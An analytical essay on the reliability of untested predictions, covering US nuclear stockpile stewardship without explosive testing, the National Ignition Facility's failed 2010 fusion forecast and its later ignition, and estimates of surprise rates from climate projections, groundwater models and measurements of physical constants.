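After 1992, people worried most about the warhead's pit, its plutonium core. Plutonium's radioactive decay damages the metal's structure and produces helium. When stockpile stewardship began, scientists had been making plutonium for barely 50 years and knew little about how it aged. The United States had also closed its pit factory at Rocky Flats in Colorado, so it could not easily replace the pits if they deteriorated.

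Many experts expected void swelling, in which the helium would gather into bubbles, the bubbles would merge into larger voids, and the metal would fairly suddenly become weaker and less dense. Reis and colleagues reported in 2016 that nobody had yet observed this. The number of bubbles increases with age, but each seems to grow only until its helium pressure balances the strength of the surrounding metal.

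The laboratories studied old plutonium from the stockpile and made a stand-in for older metal by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster than the normal kind. In 2006 they estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years. Livermore's fact sheet gives 85 to 100 years, double the previous estimates. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) treats that range as a lower limit. It adds that the laboratories had found no critical ageing problem but still wanted more work on corrosion, the stability of the metal's crystal structure, and its behaviour in hostile environments.

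Artificially aging the metal speeds up radiation damage but not slow chemical processes such as corrosion. A good result from an artificially aged sample is therefore stronger evidence about radiation damage than about other changes a pit might undergo in 85 years.

A larger gap in knowledge concerns how aged plutonium behaves when high explosives compress it, as they would in a weapon. Reis and colleagues cautioned that scientists still lacked complete data on this. Measurements of a pit at rest reduce the concern without eliminating it, and the seven older designs that proved unexpectedly sensitive to radioactive ageing are a reason to take it seriously.

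The absence of void swelling does not count as a surprise, because experts reasonably feared swelling but had no validated prediction that it would appear by a definite age. It could also still appear later. But the case is a useful addition to the list of weapons failures because here the experts had been too pessimistic, and collecting only cases in which a weapon turned out worse than expected would miss such errors.

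### Whether a code needs a record of correct predictions

The most direct challenge to the programme came from Hopkins and Sharp (2019), in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*. They accepted that stewardship had greatly improved scientists' understanding of weapons and that a fully predictive simulation might be possible, but asked how anyone would know that they had one. In their view, the only unequivocal evidence is a record of correct predictions made with that simulation before the outcome is known. Without nuclear tests, nobody can build such a record for the warheads in their present condition.

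Comparing the codes with old tests does not solve this problem. The laboratories increasingly calibrate their codes to experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, then accept a code only if it also agrees with the original tests of the weapon it simulates. But the great majority of those tests used newly made devices. Since then, the warheads have aged, and engineers have replaced or modified some of their parts. Hopkins and Sharp argue that nobody can be sure which old tests still represent the weapons in the stockpile.

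Hopkins and Sharp also reject the idea that small changes must have small effects, particularly in weapons that designers had trimmed to meet tight limits on size and weight. The W84's unexplained shortfall supports their view. They write that, without tests, the standard for a weapon has moved from "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance" to "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance".

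The founders and later leaders of stewardship reply that their evidence is better than this suggests. In Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015), Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz explained the original plan. Scientists would divide the explosion into separate processes, measure each one in experiments, and use the results to validate a simulation of that process. They would then combine the simulations and compare the result with past tests. Frank Klotz, who ran the agency responsible for the weapons, said this approach had produced more detailed knowledge than explosive testing could.

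Detailed knowledge of the parts does not amount to a tested prediction of the whole, though Klotz may be right about that knowledge. Don Haynes, who coordinates Los Alamos's work in Nevada, warned in a 2025 letter in the laboratory's magazine that interactions between many parts could produce unforeseen behaviour. He had spent years running simulation codes and had learned "how easily they can yield incorrect results". Rather than resume nuclear testing, he wants to run experiments that combine several processes under conditions as close as possible to the real ones, so that the remaining extrapolation is small. Some of these use plutonium and high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

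A 2012 National Research Council report had already concluded that the technical means of maintaining the stockpile without tests were better than its 2002 predecessor had anticipated. It cited the discovery and repair of significant problems, including one with Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 missile warhead. The United States had stopped making Fogbank in the mid-1990s, and when it needed more, production at first went badly. The laboratories and factories did not recertify the process until 2008. They solved the problem without a nuclear test, but it was a manufacturing problem, not a failed prediction of yield.

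The laboratories' formal answer to uncertainty is to compare it with a weapon's safety margin:

confidence ratio = M ÷ U

M is the gap between the best estimate of some quantity and the minimum the weapon needs. U is the uncertainty in those two figures. A ratio of M to U well above one gives high confidence. The device in the earlier example needs 100 units of some input, with a possible error of 15. At 130 units, the original design has a ratio of 30 ÷ 15, or 2. At 110 units, the trimmed design has a ratio of 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.7.

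This approach handles errors of roughly the expected size well, but it depends on a realistic estimate of U. If the true error in the example were 35 units, the design that appeared safe could end up with 95 units and fail. The National Academies found that the choice of model mattered more than the values of the inputs, so a U based mainly on the inputs would be too small. A nuclear test is one of the few ways to discover an error that nobody has included in U.

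In his reply to Hopkins and Sharp, Miller first argues, as he did in 1987, that no weapon went through enough nuclear tests to determine its reliability. He adds that, with very few exceptions, the tested device differed from the weapon as the military would use it. Certification always rested on expert judgement, which drew on a handful of nuclear tests, other experiments, simulations and margins. He also points out that a test revealed little about why a weapon had worked.

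This makes the difference between the testing era and the present smaller, but does not eliminate it. One test can show that something is badly wrong, as it did with the W52 and the W80, even though a few tests can't establish that a weapon is 99 percent reliable. Miller knows this well, since he helped to compile those cases in 1987.

Miller is less convincing when he responds to Hopkins and Sharp's central claim that, without nuclear tests, nobody could demonstrate correct predictions for the weapons in their current state. He answers that the programme makes such predictions regularly, but in the same passage he agrees that nobody has exploded any of the stockpiled weapons in its aged condition. The laboratories check their predictions about ageing explosives and metals against measurements. They cannot check the yield of the complete weapon, which was what Hopkins and Sharp had in mind.

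Part of the disagreement is about how much proof the country needs. Miller thinks the remaining risks are minimal and that a test would not reduce them much. Hopkins and Sharp call the risk uncontrolled, because nobody has a reliable way to find out whether the assessments are wrong. They are unimpressed by 25 years without a problem that required a test, because some earlier problems showed up only in nuclear tests.

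They are right about this last point. American laboratories have reported no surprising yields since 1992, but they have measured no yields in that time. They have succeeded in explaining old data and finding faults in components. This record gives almost no evidence of how often their predictions of yield would fail, so neither side can use it to show that the rate is low or high. There is still a good deal of indirect evidence in favour of the existing weapons, including generous margins, closely related designs that worked, and codes that fit a growing share of the old tests.

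### Calls for new tests, and newer warheads

Mark Schneider revived the argument in September 2025 with *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. Miller's paper is a reply to it. Schneider compared stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without ever flying them, and alleged that the stockpile's annual certification had become "a quasi-political exercise" at laboratories with an interest in the outcome.

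Each year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command separately tell the president whether a nuclear test is necessary. Miller wrote in November 2025 that these officials still saw no technical need for one. President Trump's threats to resume testing, which Kimball described in October 2026, do not contradict that judgment, because he was not responding to any reported fault in an American warhead.

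Miller's change of mind is some evidence for the programme. In March 1992 he told Congress, "We are not ready today for significantly reduced nuclear test limits." He now says the laboratories have found the methods that were missing then. He is not a neutral judge, because he was one of the small group that planned stewardship and he later ran Livermore. But he also thinks overconfidence is the main risk at the laboratories, and he recommends a thorough outside review with access to the classified data. He says the last such review took place in 1999.

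He does not think a few demonstration tests would cure overconfidence, because they would probably succeed and so might make it worse. Only a large programme that attempted difficult designs and allowed for failure would teach designers humility, and he considers such a programme unnecessary and too expensive. Testing cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.6 billion in today's money, and he expects it would now cost substantially more. The weapons agency's entire budget for research, testing and engineering is about $3.3 billion.

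The case for doing without tests has always been strongest for weapons that stay close to their tested designs. Even the Arms Control Association, which argued in 2011 that science had replaced testing, warned that unnecessary modifications could add up and undermine confidence in the warheads. Hopkins and Sharp had a similar worry, but they wanted to address it with tests.

The laboratories are now moving further from the designs they tested. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences advised against new designs without testing. Ten years later, the National Research Council thought some changes to nuclear components could be credible if they stayed within the range of tested designs, but it wanted each change analysed separately. Miller says the programme is just beginning to consider weapons further from those designs. In *From Stewardship to Transformation*, Roberts (2025) writes that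 the programme's focus is shifting from maintaining old warheads to innovation.

In the same volume, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, describes how this affects the W87-1, a new warhead for the Sentinel missile. Problems with the missile have delayed the warhead's flight tests. To keep the warhead on schedule and postpone the need for full-scale flight tests by several years, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, are using simulations, other experiments and radiation data from the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's laser-fusion centre. The flights will eventually let engineers check at least some of their predictions, but they have no prospect of checking the predicted yield.

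## Laser fusion at the National Ignition Facility: a forecast outside the tested range

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) provides one of the few public cases since 1992 in which the weapons laboratories made a major forecast by simulation and then ran the full experiment. NIF is a laser at Livermore that compresses capsules of fusion fuel about two millimetres wide. The experiments share some physics with a nuclear explosion, but scientists can publish much of the work. According to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012), the facility's express purpose was to validate the weapons codes. Before the first serious attempt at ignition, NIF's scientists published yield forecasts that proved hundreds of times too high.

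### What the laser does to the fuel

A National Academies panel defined ignition as a gain greater than one, meaning that the fusion reactions release more energy than the laser delivers to the target. Ignition in this sense falls far short of what a power station needs, because the laser uses about 300 megajoules (MJ) of electricity to deliver 2 MJ.

The laser's 192 beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre long and heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. The capsule in the middle has a shell lined with a thin layer of frozen hydrogen fuel. The X-rays blast material off the outside of the shell, and the recoil drives the rest inward. If the implosion is fast and even enough, a hot spot forms at the centre and hydrogen nuclei begin to fuse. Fusion produces alpha particles (helium nuclei), which can heat the surrounding fuel and make more of it fuse.

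This feedback makes the yield very sensitive to small faults. A capsule just short of the threshold loses heat faster than the alpha particles supply it, so it yields far less than one just above. *Planning for the National Ignition Campaign on NIF* (Lindl, 2008) gives a formula for the safety margin that raises the speed of the imploding fuel to the power of 5.9. If the fuel moves at 300 kilometres per second instead of the intended 370, about a fifth slower, that term falls to (300 ÷ 370)^5.9, or 0.29, of its intended value. Slower fuel also carries less kinetic energy, which adds another factor of (300 ÷ 370)², or 0.66. Together, these factors reduce the margin to about a fifth of its intended value.

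### The forecast and the evidence for it

In October 2010 the NIF team planned to use a plastic capsule and about 1.3 MJ of laser energy. In *Progress Towards Ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, Lindl, Atherton and colleagues described an ensemble of two-dimensional simulations that varied the laser, the target and the experimental settings within the ignition campaign's tolerances. If the campaign met all its specifications, they expected about two-thirds of shots to yield more than 1 MJ, with a median of about 8 MJ. They said these estimates would change as data came in.

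The forecast drew on more than two decades of experiments with two smaller lasers, Nova and Omega. *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, a slide history of the field, cites underground experiments at much larger energies, called Halite/Centurion, and quotes a 1990 review that considered the basic feasibility of high gain settled. By energy alone, NIF lay between cases that scientists had already tested. But the larger experiments could show only that a capsule would ignite with enough energy, and NIF's designers needed to know the minimum energy required.

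In 2009 the team tested the cylinder at 1 MJ, about thirty times the energy any laser had previously put into one. It reached about 3.3 million degrees, consistent with the simulations, and the X-rays seemed even enough for ignition. The codes did well, but these tests did not cover the compression of a frozen fuel layer. The team fired the first shot with such a layer in September 2010, mainly to show that the equipment worked together.

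Livermore had also rehearsed the campaign on a computer. According to Lindl, a "red team" secretly altered the physics in a simulation, using dice to choose errors within the known uncertainties, typically 10 to 20 percent. The altered target failed to ignite. A "blue team" that did not know the cause then used simulated measurements to adjust the laser and achieved the required precision. The exercise showed that the team could correct the kinds of errors it had thought of, but it could not reveal kinds that nobody had thought of, because the simulation contained only the physics programmed into it.

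In *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2010), Koonin, then an under secretary at the Department of Energy, raised this concern while there was still time to act on it. He told the team to keep asking "How could we be wrong?" He also wanted it to compare its two main codes with others, and to distinguish clearly between simulations run before a shot and those adjusted afterwards.

### Two and a half kilojoules

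The campaign ended on September 30, 2012. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012) lists 84 of 86 main milestones as complete. The two exceptions were ignition and a limited amount of heating by alpha particles. The best shots yielded about 2.5 kilojoules, which is 1/400 of a megajoule and 1/3,200 of the predicted median.

The laser and the targets had worked well. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside experts, who blamed the simulation codes. Even the latest simulations had predicted that the designs would ignite or at least show substantial alpha heating. The reviewers thought the codes could no longer help much in choosing the next experiments.

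One shot below 1 MJ would have been unremarkable, since about a third of the forecast distribution was below that yield. But the campaign fired more than two dozen capsules with frozen fuel layers, and none came close to 1 MJ. That meets the definition of a surprise, although the forecast assumed that the campaign would meet its design specifications. *Progress towards ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, a 2013 paper with the same title as Lindl's, reports that the team reached about 80 to 90 percent of most design values separately, but never all at once. A defender could therefore say that the campaign never tested the forecast.

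This defence is weak because the parts that engineers controlled directly were mostly good enough. The capsules and ice layers that Livermore analysed were generally much smoother than required. The implosion missed its targets, and the codes were supposed to predict it. The failures should still count as one surprise instead of two dozen, because the shots shared the same causes.

### Uneven X-rays, flawed capsules and a thin membrane

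The first clue was that the X-rays pushed the capsule less effectively than expected. Crandall reports that modellers had to adjust the simulated X-ray drive by up to 60 percent to match the measured implosion. Better data on the shell material later reduced the correction to about 20 percent. Shell material also mixed into the fuel sooner than predicted. When the fuel moved faster than about 300 kilometres per second, the mixing cut the yield sharply, so the team could not raise the yield just by driving the implosion faster.

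Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012), in *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, tried to reproduce the shots in simulation afterwards. They adjusted the X-ray drive until the simulated implosion matched the measured timing, speed and compression, then added the measured roughness of each capsule. The simulated yields were still usually five to ten times too high. This gap is much smaller than in the original forecast because the simulations started from an implosion known to be weaker than planned.

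Researchers also tried exaggerating known flaws in the simulations. Making the capsule surface five times rougher than measured reproduced the observed yield and temperature, but the simulated shell broke apart and the compression was too low. Adding a large amount of shell material to the hot spot also reproduced the yield, but did not match other measurements. A modeller who had checked only the yield could have accepted either explanation.

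Later experiments identified three effects that the simulations had underestimated. The X-rays were less even than expected, which distorted the compressed core. In some shots, more shell material reached the hot spot than predicted. The third effect came from the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place. As Reis and colleagues note, the membrane was 110 nanometres thick, about 1,700 times thinner than the capsule's shell, yet X-ray images showed defects where it had touched the capsule.

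Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, reports what happened when Clark's group included all three effects in simulations of a shot from March 2012:

| Simulation | Simulated yield ÷ measured yield |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 125 |
| Best earlier two-dimensional | 15 |
| Three-dimensional, with the three effects | 1.5 |

This is strong evidence that the group had found the main causes, but it is a hindcast, made three years after the shot with the help of later experiments.

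### Why the earlier checks missed these effects

The X-ray images the team had relied on missed some of the unevenness because they recorded the shape of the glowing hot spot but not of the cold, dense fuel around it. Engineers later added neutron detectors, which indicated that the cold fuel was lopsided even in shots whose X-ray images looked acceptable. The 2009 tests could not have revealed this because their capsules had no frozen fuel layer.

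Two-dimensional simulations assume that the capsule is symmetric around an axis, so they cannot properly represent a single bump, a scratch or a beam that is slightly too strong on one side. They also prevent hot material from flowing across the axis, which makes it come to rest too neatly at the centre. In Clark's comparison, flows in a three-dimensional simulation were almost twice as fast, and their energy did not heat the fuel.

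The three-dimensional simulation took two million hours of processor time and still predicted a yield that was much too high. It ran at half the resolution of the two-dimensional runs, and modeling small bumps on the capsule required about five times finer detail than the standard runs provided.

The modellers did account for the membrane. They represented it by making the shell slightly thicker where the membrane touched it, and finer simulations suggested that this simplification was adequate. In 2012 Clark and colleagues still described the membrane's influence on the final shape of the implosion as very minor. It took new experiments to show that both the simplification and the finer simulations used to justify it were wrong.

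### Ignition, ten years late

The failure made later forecasts more cautious. An NNSA report of May 2016, quoted by FYI: Science Policy News, said the question was whether NIF could ignite in its existing form, "not when it will occur". *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, a July 2022 paper on estimating the chance that every available model is wrong, put current estimates of the laser energy needed at roughly 5 to 10 MJ, depending on the model. An early prediction had been 1 MJ.

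NIF achieved ignition five months later with 2.05 MJ of laser energy. According to *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022), a shot in August 2021 had yielded 1.35 MJ, far above the previous record, but the next experiments were disappointing. The team then raised the laser's energy, changed how the beams fired and improved the target. The shot on December 5, 2022 yielded 3.15 MJ, even though the capsule had known flaws.

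| | Fusion yield (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 2010 | 8 | About 6 |
| Best of the campaign to 2012 | 0.0025 | About 0.002 |
| August 2021 | 1.35 | Below 1 |
| December 2022 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 5.2 | About 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The 8.6 MJ yield reported by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was still the highest announced as of late 2026. The laboratory has since limited the laser to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes worn equipment. The record is close to the median forecast of 2010, but it does not show that the forecast was right, because reaching it took 2.08 MJ of laser energy instead of 1.3 MJ and a target redesigned in response to years of failures.

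### A forecast that learned from failed shots

Before the December 2022 shot, a Livermore group estimated a 74 percent chance of ignition, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. The group published the work in *Science* as *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025).

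The spread of outcomes in the 2010 ensemble came from tolerances and known uncertainties that the designers had chosen, whereas the newer method took part of its spread from past errors. Spears had described the approach several years earlier in *Deep learning for physics*. The group first trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on a large set of simulations. It then used experimental results to correct the network and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

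A simplified example shows why failed shots are useful. Suppose a simulation predicted 100 units of energy for each of four old shots, which actually gave 20, 35, 40 and 60. It now predicts 200 for an improved design that needs 60 to ignite, so ignition looks certain if the simulation is right. But if the new shot is equally likely to suffer the same proportional loss as any of the old ones, it will give 40, 70, 80 or 120, and the chance of ignition is three in four. The real model combined many kinds of measurement, but it also used earlier shortfalls to estimate how far the result might fall below the simulation. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) called this "data-informed uncertainty" in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*.

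One correct forecast at 74 percent is modest evidence. Someone who gave ignition an even chance would have done only slightly worse, and a failure would not have been surprising either. The forecast also became widely known only after it came true, and a wrong one might have attracted much less attention. The model also predicted the spread of results from later shots of the same design, which strengthens the evidence. But the group was extrapolating a short distance, from a shot that had already yielded 1.35 MJ, whereas the 2010 team had never seen a laser-driven capsule come near ignition.

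### Vindication or warning

Officials presented ignition as a success for stockpile stewardship. Marv Adams, then head of NNSA's weapons programmes, argued that it showed the programme's methods were credible. There is a good case for this, because the codes behind NIF's design had correctly suggested that ignition was possible at laboratory scale, while some later estimates were too pessimistic. Simulations also helped scientists work out what had gone wrong.

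The codes were much worse at predicting what a particular capsule would do. Partial experiments, a computer rehearsal and a seemingly generous margin all supported the 2010 forecast, but it was wrong by a factor of hundreds. The scientists discovered the missing effects by firing the complete system repeatedly and measuring it better each time. With only one shot, or none, they would have had no reliable way to learn that the forecast was wrong. Ignition in 2022 is therefore good evidence that simulation works when combined with full trials, but much weaker evidence that it can replace them.

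Christopher Deeney, then in charge of stockpile stewardship at the NNSA, admitted to Physics Today in 2012 that if the fusion codes had been accurate, NIF would have achieved ignition by then. But he said the weapons codes were safer to rely on because scientists could tie them to many past nuclear tests. The NIF team had no earlier laser ignition to compare with, so the distinction is fair for older warheads, though less so for newer designs.

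Livermore now faces a similar extrapolation at NIF itself. It plans to raise the laser's maximum energy by less than a fifth, from 2.2 to 2.6 MJ, and says this would make yields above 30 MJ possible, more than three times the current record. The forecasters now have several ignited capsules to learn from, but none has yielded anything near 30 MJ.

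## How to estimate a surprise rate from hits and misses

Castle Bravo, the W52 warhead and the 2010 ignition forecast are well documented because something went wrong. They show how a trusted prediction can fail, but not how often. A surprise rate is the number of surprises divided by the number of predictions in some defined set that people later checked, including the many that turned out as expected and that nobody wrote a history about.

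### Why famous misses give no rate

Suppose a laboratory makes 200 predictions and 10 of them fail badly. Failures lead to investigations, so thirty years later a historian finds records of 8 of the 10. Successes leave fewer records, and the historian finds only 4 of the 190. The failure rate among the recorded predictions is 67 percent (8 of 12), although the true rate was 5 percent. Finding more cases in the same way would not help, because the longer list would have the same bias.

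A list of famous misses can also undercount failures, because laboratories don't always publish them and a prediction that nobody checks, such as the yield of an American warhead since 1992, can't appear on the list. So no standard discount would turn such a list into a rate. The remedy is to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, such as including every forecast of a certain kind published before a certain date.

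Even a complete list gives different rates depending on what counts as one prediction. By the 1987 count, more than a third of the weapon designs deployed since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. The physicist Raymond Jeanloz reported in 2000 that defects were accumulating in the stockpile at less than 1 percent per quarter century. One design out of 41 is more than 2 percent, so Jeanloz was almost certainly not counting designs.

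Both figures could be right. Suppose there are 40 designs with 1,000 warheads each. Over the years, 15 of the designs develop a fault, and each fault affects 20 warheads.

- Counted by design, the rate is 15 out of 40, or 38 percent.
- Counted by warhead, it is 300 out of 40,000, or 0.75 percent.
- If designers made ten separate predictions about each design (its yield, its behaviour in the cold and so on) and one failed in each faulty design, the rate per prediction is 15 out of 400, or about 4 percent.

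Which rate to use depends on the decision. The rate per warhead is enough to judge whether a particular warhead will work, but judging whether a whole class of weapons might fail together requires the rate per design, because a mistake in the physics, like the one behind the W80's failure in the cold, is present in every copy. The 1987 figure counts weapons that needed more tests, so it doesn't measure how often predictions failed.

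### Seventeen projections of global temperature

Climate science has a better example of a defined set. For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature up to the early 1990s for papers that projected global temperature and gave the future carbon dioxide levels behind the projection. They found 14 projections in 11 papers, the earliest from 1970. Adding the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports brought the total to 17. They left the fourth report, from 2007, out of the main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to judge it.

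They then compared each projection with the warming observed between its publication and 2017, or the year the projection ended. They called a projection consistent if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail this test because its physics was wrong or because its authors guessed wrongly about future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated the transient climate response that each projection implied:

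implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Suppose a modeller projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.5, but the forcing rose by only 1.0 and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 50 percent too warm, but the implied response to a doubling is 2.2°C in both cases, so the model was right about how the climate reacts to forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

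The best-known projection in the set is Scenario B from a 1988 paper by James Hansen's group at NASA. The group considered it perhaps the most plausible of its three scenarios. It overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, but its forcing also grew 27 percent faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mostly because the group expected more methane and halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). Scenario B therefore overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about a fifth (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

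So the miss rate is either 7 in 17 (41 percent) or 3 in 17 (18 percent). The lower figure is the right one for judging the models' physics. The higher figure is closer to what a government would have needed in 1988 to judge a forecast of 2017 temperatures, because that forecast also depended on guesses about emissions. The same choice arises with the groundwater forecasts that assumed steady rainfall.

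The list of misses also changes between the two tests. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell passed as published but failed once the forcing was taken into account, because two errors had roughly cancelled. Like several others from that decade, it ignored the time the oceans take to warm, so it projected too much warming for a given forcing. It also included only carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low.

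Neither rate is a surprise rate in the sense used so far. All three of Hansen's scenarios count among the seven misses, because A and B were too warm and C was too cool. But his group had offered A and C as extremes, and the real warming fell between them, so it did not surprise anyone who relied on the whole range. In other cases the test may be too lenient, because a projection is hard to fail when its score is very uncertain. The projection from the IPCC's third report could be compared with only 17 years of observations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change, its score could lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98.

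Global average temperature is also one of the more favourable quantities to test. Hausfather and colleagues chose it partly because it has one of the longest and most accurate records. Averaging over the whole planet also smooths out many local errors. We can't assume that a surprise rate for global temperature applies to sea ice, which the models predicted less well.

### How little 17 cases can show

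Three misses in 17 is 18 percent, but the true rate could be quite different. If it were 4 percent, 17 independent projections would still produce three or more misses about one time in 40. If it were 43 percent, three or fewer misses would be just as unusual. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from roughly 4 to 43 percent. For seven misses in 17, it runs from 18 to 67 percent.

This calculation wrongly treats the projections as independent. The three Hansen scenarios came from one model. Most of the early projections took their climate sensitivity from a few existing models, such as Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald's, so a mistake in one could have spread to several papers. The IPCC's first three reports used simple models that scientists had adjusted to match the large ones. Modern climate models have the same problem on a larger scale, because modelling centres borrow each other's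 code for clouds or oceans and adjust their models to many of the same observations.

Hausfather and colleagues also compared all the projections with warming on the same planet over overlapping years. If a natural swing had sped up the warming of the 1990s, it would have made every projection covering that decade look cooler by comparison.

Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect of this. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two cases, which is 0 if one projection's miss reveals nothing about another's and 1 if they always hit or miss together. Correlation makes the average of n cases more variable, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n cases therefore carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

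effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 17 cases and a correlation of 0.3, assumed here for illustration, the effective number of cases is 17 ÷ 5.8, or about 3. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be between 6 and 7.

Three independent cases give very little information about a rate. Even if all three were hits, the 95 percent interval for the surprise rate would run from 0 to 71 percent. More projections of the same kind would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.3 the effective number of cases can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. The correlation makes the 18 percent estimate much less certain than it looks, but it gives no reason to think the true rate is higher, because it weakens the evidence from the 14 successes as much as the evidence from the three failures.

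Measurements that agree may share an error, so counting each one as an independent confirmation can badly mislead. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) describes six early measurements of how far certain particle decays violate a basic symmetry. The six agreed reasonably well with each other, but the more accurate measurements made since 1973 differ from their average by about seven standard deviations. As of 1986, nobody had explained the difference in terms of how the experiments were done.

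### Groundwater models that needed a new concept

Hydrologists have tried to estimate how often a more drastic failure occurs, in which new data invalidates the prevailing concept of the site behind a groundwater model. That concept describes which rock layers carry water and where the water enters and leaves. In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) called such data a surprise and estimated that it turns up in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses.

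That is the closest thing to a direct estimate of how often a model's structure, rather than its inputs, turns out to be wrong. The estimate is rough. Bredehoeft called the data behind it limited, and the rate depends heavily on how the cases were collected. Hydrologists remember the projects in which a new borehole overturned the model, so a collection that relied on memory would overstate the rate. But people discover a wrong concept only if they keep collecting data, so models that nobody followed up would count as successes, which would understate the rate.

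Bredehoeft's surprises are also different from the ones counted here. The 20 to 30 percent is better read as the chance that a modeller has misunderstood the system than as the chance that a particular number will fall outside its predicted range. A hydrologist could discover that water enters an aquifer from an unexpected direction and still find that the predicted water level was about right. The prediction could also miss badly because the climate changed, even though the hydrologist had understood the aquifer correctly.

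### Ranges that were too narrow

Much larger collections exist for a related question, how often the truth falls outside the range that experts stated in advance. Henrion and Fischhoff studied this for measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. For example, Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron proved fifteen years later to be off by 0.6 percent, or three times his stated standard deviation. The error came from a faulty figure for the viscosity of air.

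The "surprise index" is the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times its stated standard deviation. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed the usual bell curve, the index would be 2 percent. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, summarise the observed values as ranging from about 10 to 40 percent.

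Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, did something similar with three databases from nuclear and particle physics. He paired the earliest measurement of each quantity with the most recent one, which he treated as the true value. For example, the recommended value for the mass of the electron in 1961 was 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007 MeV. By 1990 it was 0.51099906 MeV, so the 1961 value was off by 3.3 standard errors.

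He kept only pairs in which the new measurement was at least four times as precise as the old one. He also dropped any pair that differed by more than ten standard errors, to exclude blunders. That left 340 pairs. Between 15 and 30 percent of them differed by more than two standard errors, compared with 5 percent under a bell curve. About 5 percent differed by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times the share under a bell curve.

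Dropping the largest errors makes sense when studying ordinary uncertainty, but it is a problem when estimating a surprise rate, because the largest errors are the clearest surprises. The effect is larger in his data on forecasts. The United Nations projected the populations of 164 countries for 1985, with a low, a middle and a high figure for each. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) excludes 31 of these countries (19 percent) for extreme errors, caused for example by unexpected migration or by governments that misreported their numbers. His other paper keeps 114 countries instead of 133, apparently under the same rule.

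He also examined American government forecasts of energy production and use in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Of these, 544 had a usable range. He omitted 144 that missed by more than 100 times the stated uncertainty, because he thought the model's inputs could not explain errors that large. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, the curve that best fits the remaining forecasts puts almost half of outcomes more than two standard deviations from the forecast. If half of the remaining 400 missed by that much, restoring the 144 would raise the share from 50 to 63 percent.

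These figures need some caution. The energy forecasters produced their ranges by running a model with different assumptions about things like economic growth, and they never said how likely the ranges were to contain the truth. Shlyakhter assumed they meant 68 percent. A miss of 100 standard deviations probably means that the low and high figures were almost identical, and the forecasters probably didn't intend so narrow a range to express all their uncertainty. But people who used the forecasts had no other range to rely on.

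Shlyakhter attributes the pattern to experts estimating only the errors they know about. In his model, the true standard deviation is the stated one multiplied by a factor that is at least 1 and varies randomly from case to case. A single number, u, describes how large this factor tends to be. It can be read loosely as the ratio of unsuspected errors to those the experts allowed for.

| | Honest uncertainty (u = 0) | Physical measurements (u about 1) | Population and energy forecasts (u about 3) |
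|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes more than two stated standard deviations away | 5% | About 25% | Almost 50% |
| Stated standard deviations needed for a true 95% range | 2 | 3.8 | About 8 |

Correcting with the physicists' u would roughly double the uncertainty for a warhead whose safety margin is twice its uncertainty, reducing the laboratories' confidence ratio from 2 to about 1. Nobody knows whether this correction applies to warheads. It comes from other fields, and a laboratory that has already estimated its uncertainty generously would be correcting twice.

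A field can improve its predictions for decades without lowering its surprise rate. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime came closer to the modern value, but physicists reduced their stated errors just as quickly, so their misses stayed as large relative to those errors. The energy forecasts for 1990 were more accurate when made in 1987 than in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, and the outcomes fell outside them about as often.

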